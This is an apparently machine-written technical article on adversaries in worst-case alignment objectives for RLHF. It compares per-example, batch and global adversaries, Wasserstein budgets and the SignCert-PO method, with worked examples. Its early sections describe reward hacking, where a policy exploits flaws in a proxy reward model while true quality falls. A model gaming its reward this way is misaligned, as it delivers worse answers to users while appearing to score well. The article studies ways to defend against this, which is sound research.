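# Per-Example, Batch and Global Adversaries in Worst-Case Alignment Objectives

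## What a worst-case objective is and where its adversary can act

A worst-case objective scores an AI system by how well it does under the most damaging error, data shift or attack from some allowed set, called the uncertainty set. The adversary is usually imagined as an opponent who knows the system and picks whatever in the set hurts it most. Statisticians and engineers used such objectives long before machine learning existed. Alignment researchers now apply them to language models because the rewards used to train these models are imperfect and some users deliberately attack the models.

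The definition does not specify whether the adversary picks anew for every example, once per batch, or once for all examples. These options can favour opposite behaviour even with the same data and uncertainty set, as a small example below shows.

### Learned rewards and how they go wrong

Much of the alignment work on worst-case objectives concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chat assistants. RLHF adjusts a policy, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines in general as a map from everything observed so far to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. Little more is needed to describe standard RLHF, since one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning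 from Human Feedback*.

Lambert divides the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The fit assumes that a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one answer leads by 2 points, its chance is about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability toward the answers that score well.

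In 2022, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But the reward model provides only a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. The developer estimates it from a limited number of comparisons and then optimizes it as though it were the goal.

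*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking through the gap between true reward and proxy reward on each answer. Hacking occurs when optimization moves probability toward answers that maximize the proxy while true quality falls. Early in training, true and proxy reward usually rise together. Stronger optimization then pushes the policy toward answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length, confident tone or agreement with the user can dominate the score. Replacing human raters with an AI judge or a program that checks final answers doesn't help much, because the judge has its own blind spots and the program doesn't check how the model reached its answer.

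Nobody can compute the true reward directly, so experiments on reward hacking use a gold reward from a stronger model that stands in for the human raters. A smaller proxy model learns from the stronger model's judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits this set-up to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues. That study found the characteristic curve, in which the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward peaks and then declines.

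Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a more recent case. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of everyday instructions. The gold model preferred the Qwen model's answers to the benchmark's reference answers 37.8 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, and 26.9 percent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning against the proxy. On a summarization task, with the same algorithm and model size, the figure rose from 27.3 to 66.9 percent. A learned reward can therefore be a good guide on one task and a bad one on another, and a developer cannot tell which case applies from the proxy score alone.

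The standard safeguard is a KL penalty. Instead of maximizing the proxy reward alone, training maximizes

proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy itself produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's probability. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference model would almost never give. Implementations commonly add the reward at the end of an answer and spread the penalty over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had data.

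The KL penalty is a blunt way to hold the policy back. In one of the summarization runs by Ono and colleagues, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, even though the penalty was on throughout. A heavier penalty would have held the policy back sooner, but it would have limited good changes along with bad ones, because it measures how far the policy has moved and doesn't account for where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Wang, Liu and Blanchet make a related complaint, that such constraints don't address what the objective should be. Worst-case objectives address this by including the reward model's possible errors in the objective itself.

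### Maximizing the minimum

The underlying rule comes from Abraham Wald, who developed it for statistics from 1939 onward. Under this rule, the best decision is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. In terms of rewards, this means maximizing the minimum reward.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces how the rule entered optimization. A classical stochastic program minimizes expected loss under one known probability distribution. This is fragile because the optimizer will exploit any error in the distribution, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model. Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, replaces the distribution with a set of values that the unknown quantities could take, and minimizes the loss at the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lies between the two. Its adversary picks a probability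 distribution from a set of candidates, and the decision-maker minimizes the expected loss under the worst one. Herbert Scarf had already solved a problem of this kind in 1958, when he worked out how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

DRO was developed partly because plain robust optimization can be, as Kuhn and colleagues put it, "overly conservative for practical applications". DRO is milder because its adversary chooses a distribution, over which the loss is averaged, and cannot pick only the single worst event. The question of what the adversary controls, and at what level, therefore predates its use in alignment.

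In RLHF, the uncertainty set typically contains reward functions that could plausibly be the true one. Ono and colleagues include every reward model whose final-layer weights lie within a distance ε of the learned weights. Wang, Liu and Blanchet include, for each prompt, every list of answer rewards within a distance δ of the learned list. In both cases, a distance of zero gives ordinary optimization of the proxy, and a larger distance means less trust in the reward model. Uncertainty sets may also include shifts in the mix of users, changes in how an environment responds to actions, or attacks.

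### Three places for the minimum

Write f(π, x, u) for the reward that policy π earns on example x when the adversary picks u. The three objectives contain the same ingredients in a different order:

- **Per-example adversary:** average over x of [ min over u of f(π, x, u) ]
- **Batch adversary:** average over batches B of [ min over u of the mean of f(π, x, u) for x in B ]
- **Global adversary:** min over u of [ average over x of f(π, x, u) ]

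The developer chooses π to maximize the chosen expression. A batch of one example gives the per-example objective, and the batch objective approaches the global one as batches grow. For a fixed policy and uncertainty set, an adversary that picks more often lowers the objective at least as much as one that picks less often, since it could repeat the same pick.

A similar adversary, the group adversary, picks the group of users or tasks on which the policy's average reward is lowest, and that average becomes the policy's score. The developer defines the groups in advance and they stay fixed, whereas the examples in a batch are drawn at random.

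Researchers drew these distinctions for image classifiers years before they applied them to language models. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (2021) contrasts the usual attack, which computes a small distortion separately for each image, with a universal attack, which applies the same distortion to every image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives a physical reason to care about universal attacks. Someone who puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera adds the same pattern to every later picture, and must choose the sticker before seeing any of them. A defence that assumes a new distortion for each picture prepares for an attacker with far more freedom than this one.

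Mummadi and colleagues wanted to train against the universal attack, but generating a new one at every training step required too much computation. They instead split each batch of images into smaller "heaps" and generated one shared distortion per heap, which takes about as much computation as generating one per image. Their batch adversary approximates the global one, and the heap size controls how closely.

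For language models, an example can mean a prompt or a single answer to it. Ono and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt and give every answer its own adversary, so two answers to the same prompt can face different hypothetical reward models. This is a finer division than choosing one reward model per prompt.

### Two prompts and two hypotheses

Suppose users send only two prompts, A and B, equally often. The policy can give a bold answer or a safe answer, and the safe answer is worth 1 on either prompt. The developer has two hypotheses about the true reward and cannot tell which is right.

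| | Bold answer on A | Bold answer on B | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | −4 | 10 | 1 |

A per-example adversary chooses a hypothesis separately for each prompt. It picks hypothesis 2 on prompt A and hypothesis 1 on prompt B, which makes the bold answer worth −4 on both. The safe answer scores 1, so the best policy is to play safe everywhere.

A global adversary has to pick one hypothesis for both prompts. Bold answers to both earn an average of (10 − 4)/2 = 3 under hypothesis 1 and (−4 + 10)/2 = 3 under hypothesis 2, so the best policy is to be bold everywhere. Under either hypothesis, the gain on one prompt offsets the loss on the other. A policy that was bold on A and safe on B would lose that offset, and its average would fall to (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5 under hypothesis 2.

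A batch adversary sees a random handful of prompts and picks one hypothesis for the handful. It does the most damage by picking the hypothesis under which bold answers fail on whichever prompt is more common in the batch. If the rarer prompt appears m times in a batch of n, the batch mean for bold answers is

(10m − 4(n − m))/n = 14m/n − 4.

In a batch of 2, the prompts match half the time, which gives m = 0 and a mean of −4. Otherwise the batch has one of each prompt, and the mean is 3. The objective averages the two cases to (−4 + 3)/2 = −0.5, which is below the safe answer's 1.

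For a batch of 8 there are five kinds of split.

| Split between the prompts | Chance | Worst batch mean for bold answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 2/256 | −4 |
| 7 and 1 | 16/256 | −2.25 |
| 6 and 2 | 56/256 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 3 | 112/256 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 4 | 70/256 | 3 |

Weighting each mean by its chance and adding the results gives 278/256, or 1.09, so bold answers now do slightly better than safe ones. For a batch of 6, the splits have chances of 2/64, 12/64, 30/64 and 20/64, with worst means of −4, −1.67, 0.67 and 3. The same calculation gives 52/64, or 0.81, so safe answers still do better at that size.

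| Adversary picks | Value of bold answers | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| For each example | −4 | Safe |
| For each batch of 2 | −0.5 | Safe |
| For each batch of 6 | 0.81 | Safe |
| For each batch of 8 | 1.09 | Bold |
| For each batch of 64 | 2.30 | Bold |
| Once for everything | 3 | Bold |

A batch of 7 gives the same 0.81 as a batch of 6, so the preferred policy flips at a batch size of 8, even though the users and rewards stay the same. A developer who moved to hardware with more memory and raised the batch size from 6 to 8 would get the opposite behaviour from the same written objective. This is a good reason to treat batch size as part of the specification whenever the adversary works on batches. Larger batches bring the value closer to 3, with a shortfall that shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Mixing the two answers at random does not soften the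 flip, because a policy that is bold with the same probability on both prompts scores between always safe and always bold.

The objectives at both ends of the table have drawbacks. The per-example objective is over-conservative. It favors safe answers, which earn 1 per prompt, even though bold answers would earn 3 on average under either hypothesis. It gives up those 2 points per prompt to guard against bold answers failing on both A and B, which cannot happen under either hypothesis.

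The global objective is exploitable, meaning that a policy can score high on it and still fail in ways that matter. Here the average is 3 even though half of all prompts receive an answer worth −4, because good answers to the other half offset the bad ones. The developer knows that half the prompts will get bad answers, but not which half. Most people would accept this trade if −4 stood for a dull essay. If it stood for dangerous medical advice, the average would be a poor description of what the policy does.

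The uncertainty set also affects how mild the global adversary is. If we add a third hypothesis under which bold answers are worth −4 on both prompts, the global adversary will pick it, and the value drops from 3 to −4, matching the per-example value at the other end of the table. A global adversary differs from a per-example one only when something links the prompts, so that a pick that hurts on A helps on B. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove a related general result: if the set limits the errors on each prompt separately and the policy is free to treat each prompt separately, the worst global pick combines the worst picks for each prompt. A developer who moves the minimum outside the average without linking the errors across prompts may gain nothing.

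### The competing positions

Ono and colleagues defend using a separate adversary for each answer. They argue that a single worst-case reward applies the same correction to every answer, whether or not the reward model scores it reliably. They concede that their version is more conservative than one with a shared adversary.

A batch or group adversary has less freedom than one that picks for each answer, but it can still expose harm that an overall average would hide, provided that the harm is concentrated in particular batches or groups. Supporters of a global adversary argue that if there is one true reward function, or one attack that an opponent must fix in advance, the objective should allow only errors that can happen together.

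Wang, Liu and Blanchet question the other positions' use of low reward as the measure of damage. They would have the adversary maximize regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function.

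## When a finer-grained adversary is harsher and when it is milder

Replacing a global adversary with a per-example one can change either how many examples a single choice must cover or how many examples share one budget for the adversary's changes. A red team faces a shared choice if it must write one attack prompt and use it unchanged on 100 harmful requests. If it can instead divide 1,000 attempts among those requests as it likes, it has a shared budget.

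Dividing the adversary more finely makes it harsher when examples share a choice and milder when they share a budget. A red team that must use the same attack on every request is limited, since an attack tailored to each request would work at least as well. A shared budget helps the red team because it can use most of its attempts on the few requests where the model is weakest, which a rule of ten attempts per request would prevent.

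### One pick for many examples

Fix the policy and the uncertainty set, and let V(n) be the value of the batch objective when each batch holds n examples drawn independently. V(1) is then the per-example value. Let G be the global value. The ordering is

V(1) ≤ V(2) ≤ V(3) ≤ … ≤ G.

No batch value V(n) exceeds G. On each batch, the adversary's best pick does at least as much damage as any fixed pick u, so V(n), the average over batches, is at most the average reward under u across all examples. When u is the global adversary's pick, that average reward is G.

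To compare batches of n and n + 1, take a batch of n + 1 examples and leave out one example at a time. This produces n + 1 smaller batches, and the mean of the full batch is the average of their means. Write mᵢ(u) for the mean reward under pick u when example i is left out. An adversary that must use one pick for all the smaller batches can do no more damage than one that picks anew for each, so

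min over u of [ average over i of mᵢ(u) ] ≥ average over i of [ min over u of mᵢ(u) ].

Each smaller batch is itself a random batch of n examples. Averaging over all possible batches therefore turns the left side into V(n + 1) and the right side into V(n). The argument also works for batches drawn without replacement from a fixed dataset. In that case, V(n) equals G when the batch is the whole dataset.

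The two sides are equal when the same hypothesis is worst for all the smaller batches. Batches of 6 and 7 gave the same value in the earlier two-prompt example because leaving one prompt out of a batch of 7 can produce a tie but cannot reverse the majority, so the same hypothesis stays worst. In a batch of 8 with four prompts of each kind, the worst hypothesis depends on which prompt is left out, and the value rises.

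The same result holds in stochastic programming, where a planner optimizes a decision against a sample of scenarios. *Validating Sample Average Approximation Solutions with Negatively Dependent Batches* (2014) calls it well known that the expected minimum cost on a sample is at most the true minimum. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) gives the step-by-step version for a planner who maximizes, and credits it to work from 1999. In both cases the planner overfits the sample, so its result looks better than it should. A batch adversary overfits its batch in the same way, which biases its estimate of the global worst case downward.

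Dividing users into finer groups also makes a group adversary at least as harsh. If a developer splits one group of users into two, the original group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so the worst group average can only stay the same or fall.

The gap between the per-example and global values depends on whether the adversary's worst choice differs between examples. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by taking the dot product of a feature vector φ and a weight vector, and the adversary may shift the weights by a vector of length at most ε. The worst shift for a single answer points opposite to φ and lowers the score by ε‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the length of φ. A single shift applied to many answers lowers their average score by at most ε times the length of their average feature vector. If ten answers have feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, separate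 shifts lower the average score by up to ε, while a single shift lowers it by at most ε/√10, or about 0.32ε. If all ten vectors point the same way, a single shift can also lower the average by ε.

### Separate picks that combine into a global one

A global adversary is weaker than a per-example one only if the uncertainty set excludes some combination of picks. Suppose that a global pick is a function u(x) that assigns a pick to every example, and that the set contains every such function whose value at each example lies in that example's own set. The uncertainty set is then a product over examples, and

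min over functions u of [ average of f(π, x, u(x)) ] = average of [ min over u of f(π, x, u) ].

The two sides are equal. The left side is at least as large as the right because no function is worse on an example than that example's worst pick. The right side is at least as large as the left because the adversary can combine the worst picks for each example into one global pick, which the product structure guarantees is in the set.

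Mathematicians call this an interchange rule because it swaps the minimum and the average. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Roger Wets give a standard version in their textbook *Variational Analysis*. With finitely many prompts, the short argument above proves the rule. With infinitely many, the separate worst picks must also form a function regular enough to average, and the set of functions must allow values from different functions to be combined. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) gives the usual condition, that the functions form a "decomposable" space, meaning that one can take any function in the space, replace its values on some of the examples with those of any bounded function, and stay in the space. Bùi and Combettes (2023), in *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions*, unify several versions of the rule under weaker conditions. They note that without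 such conditions the average of the separate minima is only a lower bound on the global minimum, which is the ordering V(1) ≤ G.

The weight shift in the earlier example fails the cut-and-paste test. Changing the weights to lower one answer's score also changes the scores of other answers, so the adversary cannot combine the ten separate shifts into one. A set whose only constraint is a limit on the reward error for each prompt passes. In tasks with many steps, an uncertainty set has the same product form if the adversary may pick independently at each state of the environment, a property that Grand-Clément and others call rectangularity.

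The interchange rule holds for any fixed policy, including a language model. Finding the best policy is harder because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the developer's choice is also shared across prompts. Suppose that, after the adversary's most harmful choice, a bold answer is worth 5 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B, while a safe answer is worth 1 on either. A policy that could treat the prompts separately would be bold on A and safe on B, for an average of 3. A model that cannot tell the prompts apart must give the same kind of answer to both, and averages 1 either way. The adversary is equally strong in both cases, so the drop from 3 to 1 comes entirely from the model's inability to treat the prompts differently.

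Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model can't choose its policy independently for each prompt, as their result assumes. They treat the prompt-by-prompt solution as a target that the model approximates as well as its parameters allow. In their view, the parameters couple the prompts but don't change the objective. That is right if damage means low reward. If damage means regret relative to a rival policy that must also be a language model, the coupling also affects the adversary. The worst reward error on one prompt then depends on the choice of rival, which depends partly on the rival's answers to all the other prompts.

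### One budget for many examples

When the adversary chooses a separate change for each example, the harm it can do depends on whether the developer limits the size of each change or only the average size. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and a change of size 1 makes the model fail on any of them while a smaller change has no effect. If each change is limited to 0.1, the adversary cannot cause any failures. If only the average is limited to 0.1, the changes can total 10, so the adversary can make a change of size 1 to ten prompts, leave the other 90 alone, and cause ten failures.

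If every change is at most 0.1, then the average change is also at most 0.1. The average limit therefore permits everything the per-example limit permits, and more. If the limit of 0.1 applied instead to the *total* change across all 100 prompts, it would be stricter than a limit of 0.1 on each.

Batch adversaries fall between per-example and global ones. If the adversary can pool its budget within batches of 5, each pool holds 0.5 units and no prompt fails. With batches of 10, each pool is enough to make one prompt fail, and the total is again ten. Merging pools never weakens this adversary. If an adversary must instead make a single choice for each batch, merging batches never strengthens it.

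Wasserstein distances are a standard way to express these limits. They measure how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, under the plan that minimizes this distance. The p-Wasserstein distance raises each distance moved to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the largest distance any mass has to move. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance, the radius, of the original. With a radius of 0.1, the 100-prompt example gives the following.

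| Ball | What it limits | Most failures among 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | Average change, to 0.1 | 10 |
| 2-Wasserstein | Average squared change, to 0.01 | 1 |
| Infinity-Wasserstein | Every change, to 0.1 | 0 |

If a failure lies at distance d and the radius ρ is smaller than d, the adversary can push at most a fraction (ρ/d)ᵖ of the examples into failure. A larger p makes large individual changes count more against the shared budget, so the budget acts more like a separate limit on each example.

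Staib and Jegelka (2017) compare the two adversaries for image classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They prove that, for any p, the worst average loss within a p-Wasserstein ball is at least the average of the worst losses when each image may move by up to the same radius. The two are equal when p is infinite. They prove this by showing that attacking each image separately moves the whole distribution by no more than the radius, so the result stays within the ball. The stronger, distributional adversary perturbs all the images jointly and uses more of its perturbation budget on those that are easier to attack.

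A Wasserstein adversary may also split an example, moving only part of its probability. With half a unit of budget left over, it can make an eleventh prompt fail half the time. Staib and Jegelka show that the error from ignoring splitting shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so splitting hardly matters in a large dataset but matters a great deal in a very small pool. Even a single prompt with an average limit of 0.1 can fail one time in ten, if the average is taken over the adversary's random choices.

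Staib and Jegelka tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their training method gives every image an initial budget of 0.1 and lets the adversary redistribute budget among the images in each batch. As they raised p from 2 to 7, the individual budgets clustered more tightly around 0.1, as the theory predicts. But against test attacks with a fixed limit per image, the best model was one trained on repeated attacks of that same kind, not one trained against the stronger, redistributing adversary. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their method may not have found the true worst case, or that the model accepted some extra loss on ordinary attacks to withstand concentrated ones. The second explanation is a reason to match the training budget to the expected attacker, even if another adversary is stronger in theory.

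### The price of a change

A shared budget can look like a per-example objective in code. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof of the formula behind this. If ρ now stands for the limit on the average cost of a change, the worst average loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average over x of [ max over x′ of ( loss(x′) − λ × cost of moving x to x′ ) ] }.

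The number λ is the penalty per unit of change. Once λ is set, it is the only link between the examples, so the adversary works on each one separately and makes a change only if the damage outweighs the penalty. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds exactly when the interchange rule holds for every λ.

In the 100-prompt example, each failure counts as a loss of 1. When λ is below 1, every prompt is worth attacking, and the expression equals 0.1λ + (1 − λ), or 1 − 0.9λ. When λ is 1 or more, no attack yields a net gain, and the expression equals 0.1λ. Its minimum is 0.1, at λ = 1, which matches the ten failures in 100 prompts found before.

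*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) turns the formula into a training method. The method fixes the penalty for changing examples in advance, finds the change to each training example that most increases the loss after subtracting the penalty, and updates the model on the changed examples. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the penalized loss has a single peak for each example, so simple hill-climbing finds the worst change. This isn't guaranteed when each example has a hard limit instead. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

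The drawback is that the developer chooses a penalty weight instead of a budget. Staib and Jegelka note that no simple formula gives the weight needed for a desired level of robustness. Sinha and colleagues instead compute a certificate after training. For any budget ρ, the expression in braces, evaluated at the chosen weight, is an upper bound on the worst average loss. Although the training loop attacks each example separately, the guarantee concerns an average, and a few examples may have moved a long way.

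As the developer loosens a limit on each prompt, failures stay at zero until the limit reaches 1 and then jump to 100. Under an average limit with splitting allowed, they rise steadily from zero to 100 over the same range. Zhang and colleagues prove that under an average limit the worst loss is always a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit does no more damage than the one before. They also note that the worst loss can jump under a limit on the largest change. A small mistake in setting a per-example limit can therefore matter far more than the same mistake in an average one.

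They also work out when each adversary can push the failure rate above a chosen level β. With a limit on every change, it can do so if more than a share β of the examples lie within that limit of a failure. With an average limit, it can do so if the total change allowed exceeds the total change needed to move the closest share β of the examples into failure. Suppose that 5 of the 100 prompts fail after a change of 0.05 and the other 95 need a change of 1. A limit of 0.1 per prompt exposes only the 5 fragile prompts. An average limit of 0.1 gives the adversary 10 units of change in total. The fragile prompts use 0.25 of these, and the rest is enough for nine more failures, or 14 in all. The per-prompt limit is better for finding fragile cases. The average limit also covers rare, large changes, which matters if the developer expects them.

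An adversary can use a shared budget for reward errors in the same way. Wang and colleagues limit the reward model's average error to ε, averaging over prompts and, within each prompt, over answers weighted by their share of the training data's coverage. The policy's exposure on an answer is its probability of giving that answer divided by that share. They find that the adversary then lowers the policy's value by ε times the largest exposure on any prompt. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts, and the largest exposure is 2 on 99 of them and 50 on the other. A separate limit of ε on each prompt would lower the policy's value by ε times the average of these exposures, or 2.48ε. The shared budget lowers it by 50ε, about twenty times as much, because the adversary puts all the error on one prompt.

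To do so, the adversary needs an enormous reward error on a single answer, which the average limit allows. Developers who think such errors are impossible can keep the average limit and also cap the change on each prompt. In the 100-prompt example, a cap of 0.5 would remove all ten failures.

### An adversary that changes nothing

A per-example adversary can also be harsh on paper and have no effect on training. Suppose that it may lower the reward of every answer by up to δ, deciding separately for each one. It will lower them all by δ. Since the probabilities of the answers to a prompt sum to 1, the policy's value becomes

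average proxy reward − δ,

whatever the policy does. The policy that was best before is still best, with or without a KL penalty. The training signal stays the same too. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, and δ cancels out of the difference. Even if the limit varied from prompt to prompt, it would change nothing, because the policy does not control which prompts arrive.

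Grand-Clément likewise states that, for sequential decisions with discounted rewards and no fixed end, adding a constant to every reward does not change the set of optimal policies. For a cut in reward to have no effect on the optimal policies, it must be the same for every option the policy can choose. An adversary that lowered the reward of every *token* by the same amount would reduce the total reward of long answers more than that of short ones, and would push the model toward shorter answers.

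For this adversary, lowering everything by δ is the worst case for every answer at once, so the per-example, batch and global values are equal.

The choice of objective can affect the best policy again if the adversary's limit is counted differently, or if the adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing reward. For example, a prompt might have two answers with proxy rewards of 1 and 0.8. If the adversary can cut each reward by up to 0.5, the best policy always gives the first answer, as it would with no adversary, and its worst-case value is 0.5. If the two cuts can total at most 0.5, the adversary applies the full cut to the likelier answer. The best policy then gives each answer half the time, and its worst-case value is 0.65. The milder adversary produces the more hedged policy, so the value of a worst-case objective is a poor guide to how cautious its policy will be.

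For regret, Wang and colleagues show that setting the same error limit for every answer does change the best policy. Lowering all rewards together would lower the comparison policy's score by the same amount, so the adversary instead lowers the rewards of answers the policy favours and raises the reward of one it rarely gives. With errors of up to 0.5 in either direction, a policy that always gives the first answer could have a regret of 0.8, since the true rewards could be 0.5 for that answer and 1.3 for the other. Giving the first answer 60 percent of the time reduces the worst-case regret to 0.48, the lowest possible.

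For an adversary that attacks absolute reward, then, a separate pick for each answer affects training only if the possible damage differs between answers to the same prompt. The direction of the comparison between levels depends on what the examples share:

| What the examples share | Harsher adversary | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One pick, such as a single reward function | Per-example | It can repeat the shared pick or find a worse one for each example |
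| Nothing, because the set is a product over examples | Neither | The separate worst picks form a valid global pick |
| A limit on the average change | Global | It can save budget on most examples and spend it on a few |
| The same maximum cut to every answer's reward | Neither | One pick is worst for all answers, and the best policy stays the same |

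## The case for a separate adversary for each answer

A reward model usually learns from many comparisons between some kinds of answer and few between others. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore have equal scores even though one score is well founded and the other is close to a guess. Supporters of a per-example adversary want to limit how much training relies on the guess while still learning from the other answer. The adversary must therefore be able to lower some scores more than others, since lowering them all equally leaves the differences between answers unchanged.

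Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give the simplest version. They set a separate error limit κ for each answer, which is larger for answers that appear in few comparisons. The adversary lowers each reward by its full κ, and the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β then gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp((reward − κ)/β).

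Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. With no adversary, the policy gives the first answer about 7.4 times as often as the second. If κ is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.1 for the second, their worst-case rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, and the policy gives the second answer about 7.4 times as often as the first.

The evidence for this version is thin. In a small simulated navigation task, the robust policy had a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for ordinary direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The robust policy also broke safety constraints 73 percent less often. On a language model with half a billion parameters, a related reweighting left preference accuracy unchanged at 0.58.

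### Sign-Certified Policy Optimization

Ono and colleagues make the most detailed version of the argument in presenting their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO). It builds on Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, usually eight in their runs, and measures each answer's advantage against the group's average reward. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If the reward model gets only the size of an advantage wrong, the update is too large or too small, but if it gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. SignCert-PO measures how easily each sign could flip.

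The reward model's final layer, the linear head, computes the reward w · h + b from a feature vector h that represents the prompt and answer. Let d be the answer's feature vector minus the average feature vector of its group. Subtracting the group's average reward removes b, so the advantage is

A = w · d.

If the adversary shifts the weights w by a vector δ, the advantage changes by δ · d. For shifts of length at most ε, the largest possible change is ε‖d‖, which occurs when δ points along d or directly against it. The sign can flip once ε‖d‖ reaches |A|, so the smallest shift that can flip it has length

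Δ = |A| / ‖d‖.

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. It is the size of the advantage divided by the answer's feature distance from the group mean.

The adversary then picks a separate shift for each answer, lowering positive advantages and raising negative ones. This moves each advantage toward zero, or past it if ε is large enough. The new advantage is the old one multiplied by a weight of 1 − ε/Δ. Here are two answers that both have an advantage of 1, with ε set to 0.5.

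| Feature distance from group mean | Radius | Weight | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |

The reward model scores the two answers equally. Training still reinforces the first, at three quarters of the usual strength, but it makes the second less likely.

The reversal also works in the other direction. An answer with an advantage of −1 and a distance of 4 ends up with an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely even though the reward model scored it below average. Under ordinary pessimism, an uncertain answer can only lose reward. The adversary here instead opposes the direction of each update, so it sometimes assumes that an answer is better than its score.

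In practice, Ono and colleagues set ε at each step to a chosen quantile of the radii in the current batch. With the quantile at 0.4, the 40 percent of answers with the smallest radii receive negative weights. The adversary still picks separately for each answer, but its strength depends on the batch, and it reverses the same share of answers whether the reward model is good or bad.

### What a shared adversary misses

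If one shift must instead apply to every answer, the most it can lower the average reward is ε‖m‖, where m is the average feature vector of all the policy's answers. The objective becomes

average proxy reward − ε‖m‖,

minus the usual KL penalty, which the shift does not affect. The correction pushes the policy along one direction, u = m/‖m‖, for all answers.

Under the shared adversary, an answer's advantage changes from A to A − ε(u · d), and this correction can differ between answers. Ono and colleagues use this formula in their toy experiment, so they slightly overstate when they say that every answer receives the same penalty. The correction depends only on where the answer lies along u, not on how reliable it is. For the answer with an advantage of 1 and a distance of 4, the shared correction lowers the advantage to −1 if d points along u, just as a separate adversary would. If d is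 at right angles to u, the advantage stays at 1. If d points against u, the advantage rises to 3, and training reinforces a doubtful answer three times as strongly as before.

The toy experiment has eight possible answers, two of which earn the highest proxy rewards but have negative true advantages. Ordinary training converged on those two. A shared correction helped only somewhat, even at the best of the 20 strengths Ono and colleagues tried. Separate weights for each answer gave the highest true reward.

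The sum of the advantages in a group can't serve as a shared objective, because advantages are differences from the group mean and always add up to zero. Rewards of 5, 2 and 2 give advantages of 2, −1 and −1. If the adversary changes the rewards to 1, 4 and 1, the advantages become −1, 2 and −1, which still add up to zero. The adversary can't lower this sum with any choice of weights. This problem doesn't affect the objective based on average reward.

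Ono and colleagues also describe a shared adversary that avoids the cancellation by attacking the sum of the positive advantages and the sum of the negative ones separately. Their own adversary is more conservative. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 1 and a distance of 4, but differ from the group in nearly opposite ways, so their d vectors add up to a vector of length 1. With ε at 0.5, choosing a reward head separately for each answer lowers both advantages to −1. A single shift can lower the sum of the advantages by at most 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, so under every reward head in the set, at least one of the answers is above average.

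The separate adversary therefore suppresses both answers to guard against a combination of errors that cannot occur. But the shared adversary leaves both advantages at 0.75 and reinforces both answers, although either one could be bad. The separate adversary discriminates more finely because each answer's correction depends on its own distance, which another answer's distance cannot cancel. Ono and colleagues also chose the separate adversary for a practical reason, which is that each weight has a simple formula, whereas the shared adversary requires a joint optimization over the group. They leave the shared adversary to future work.

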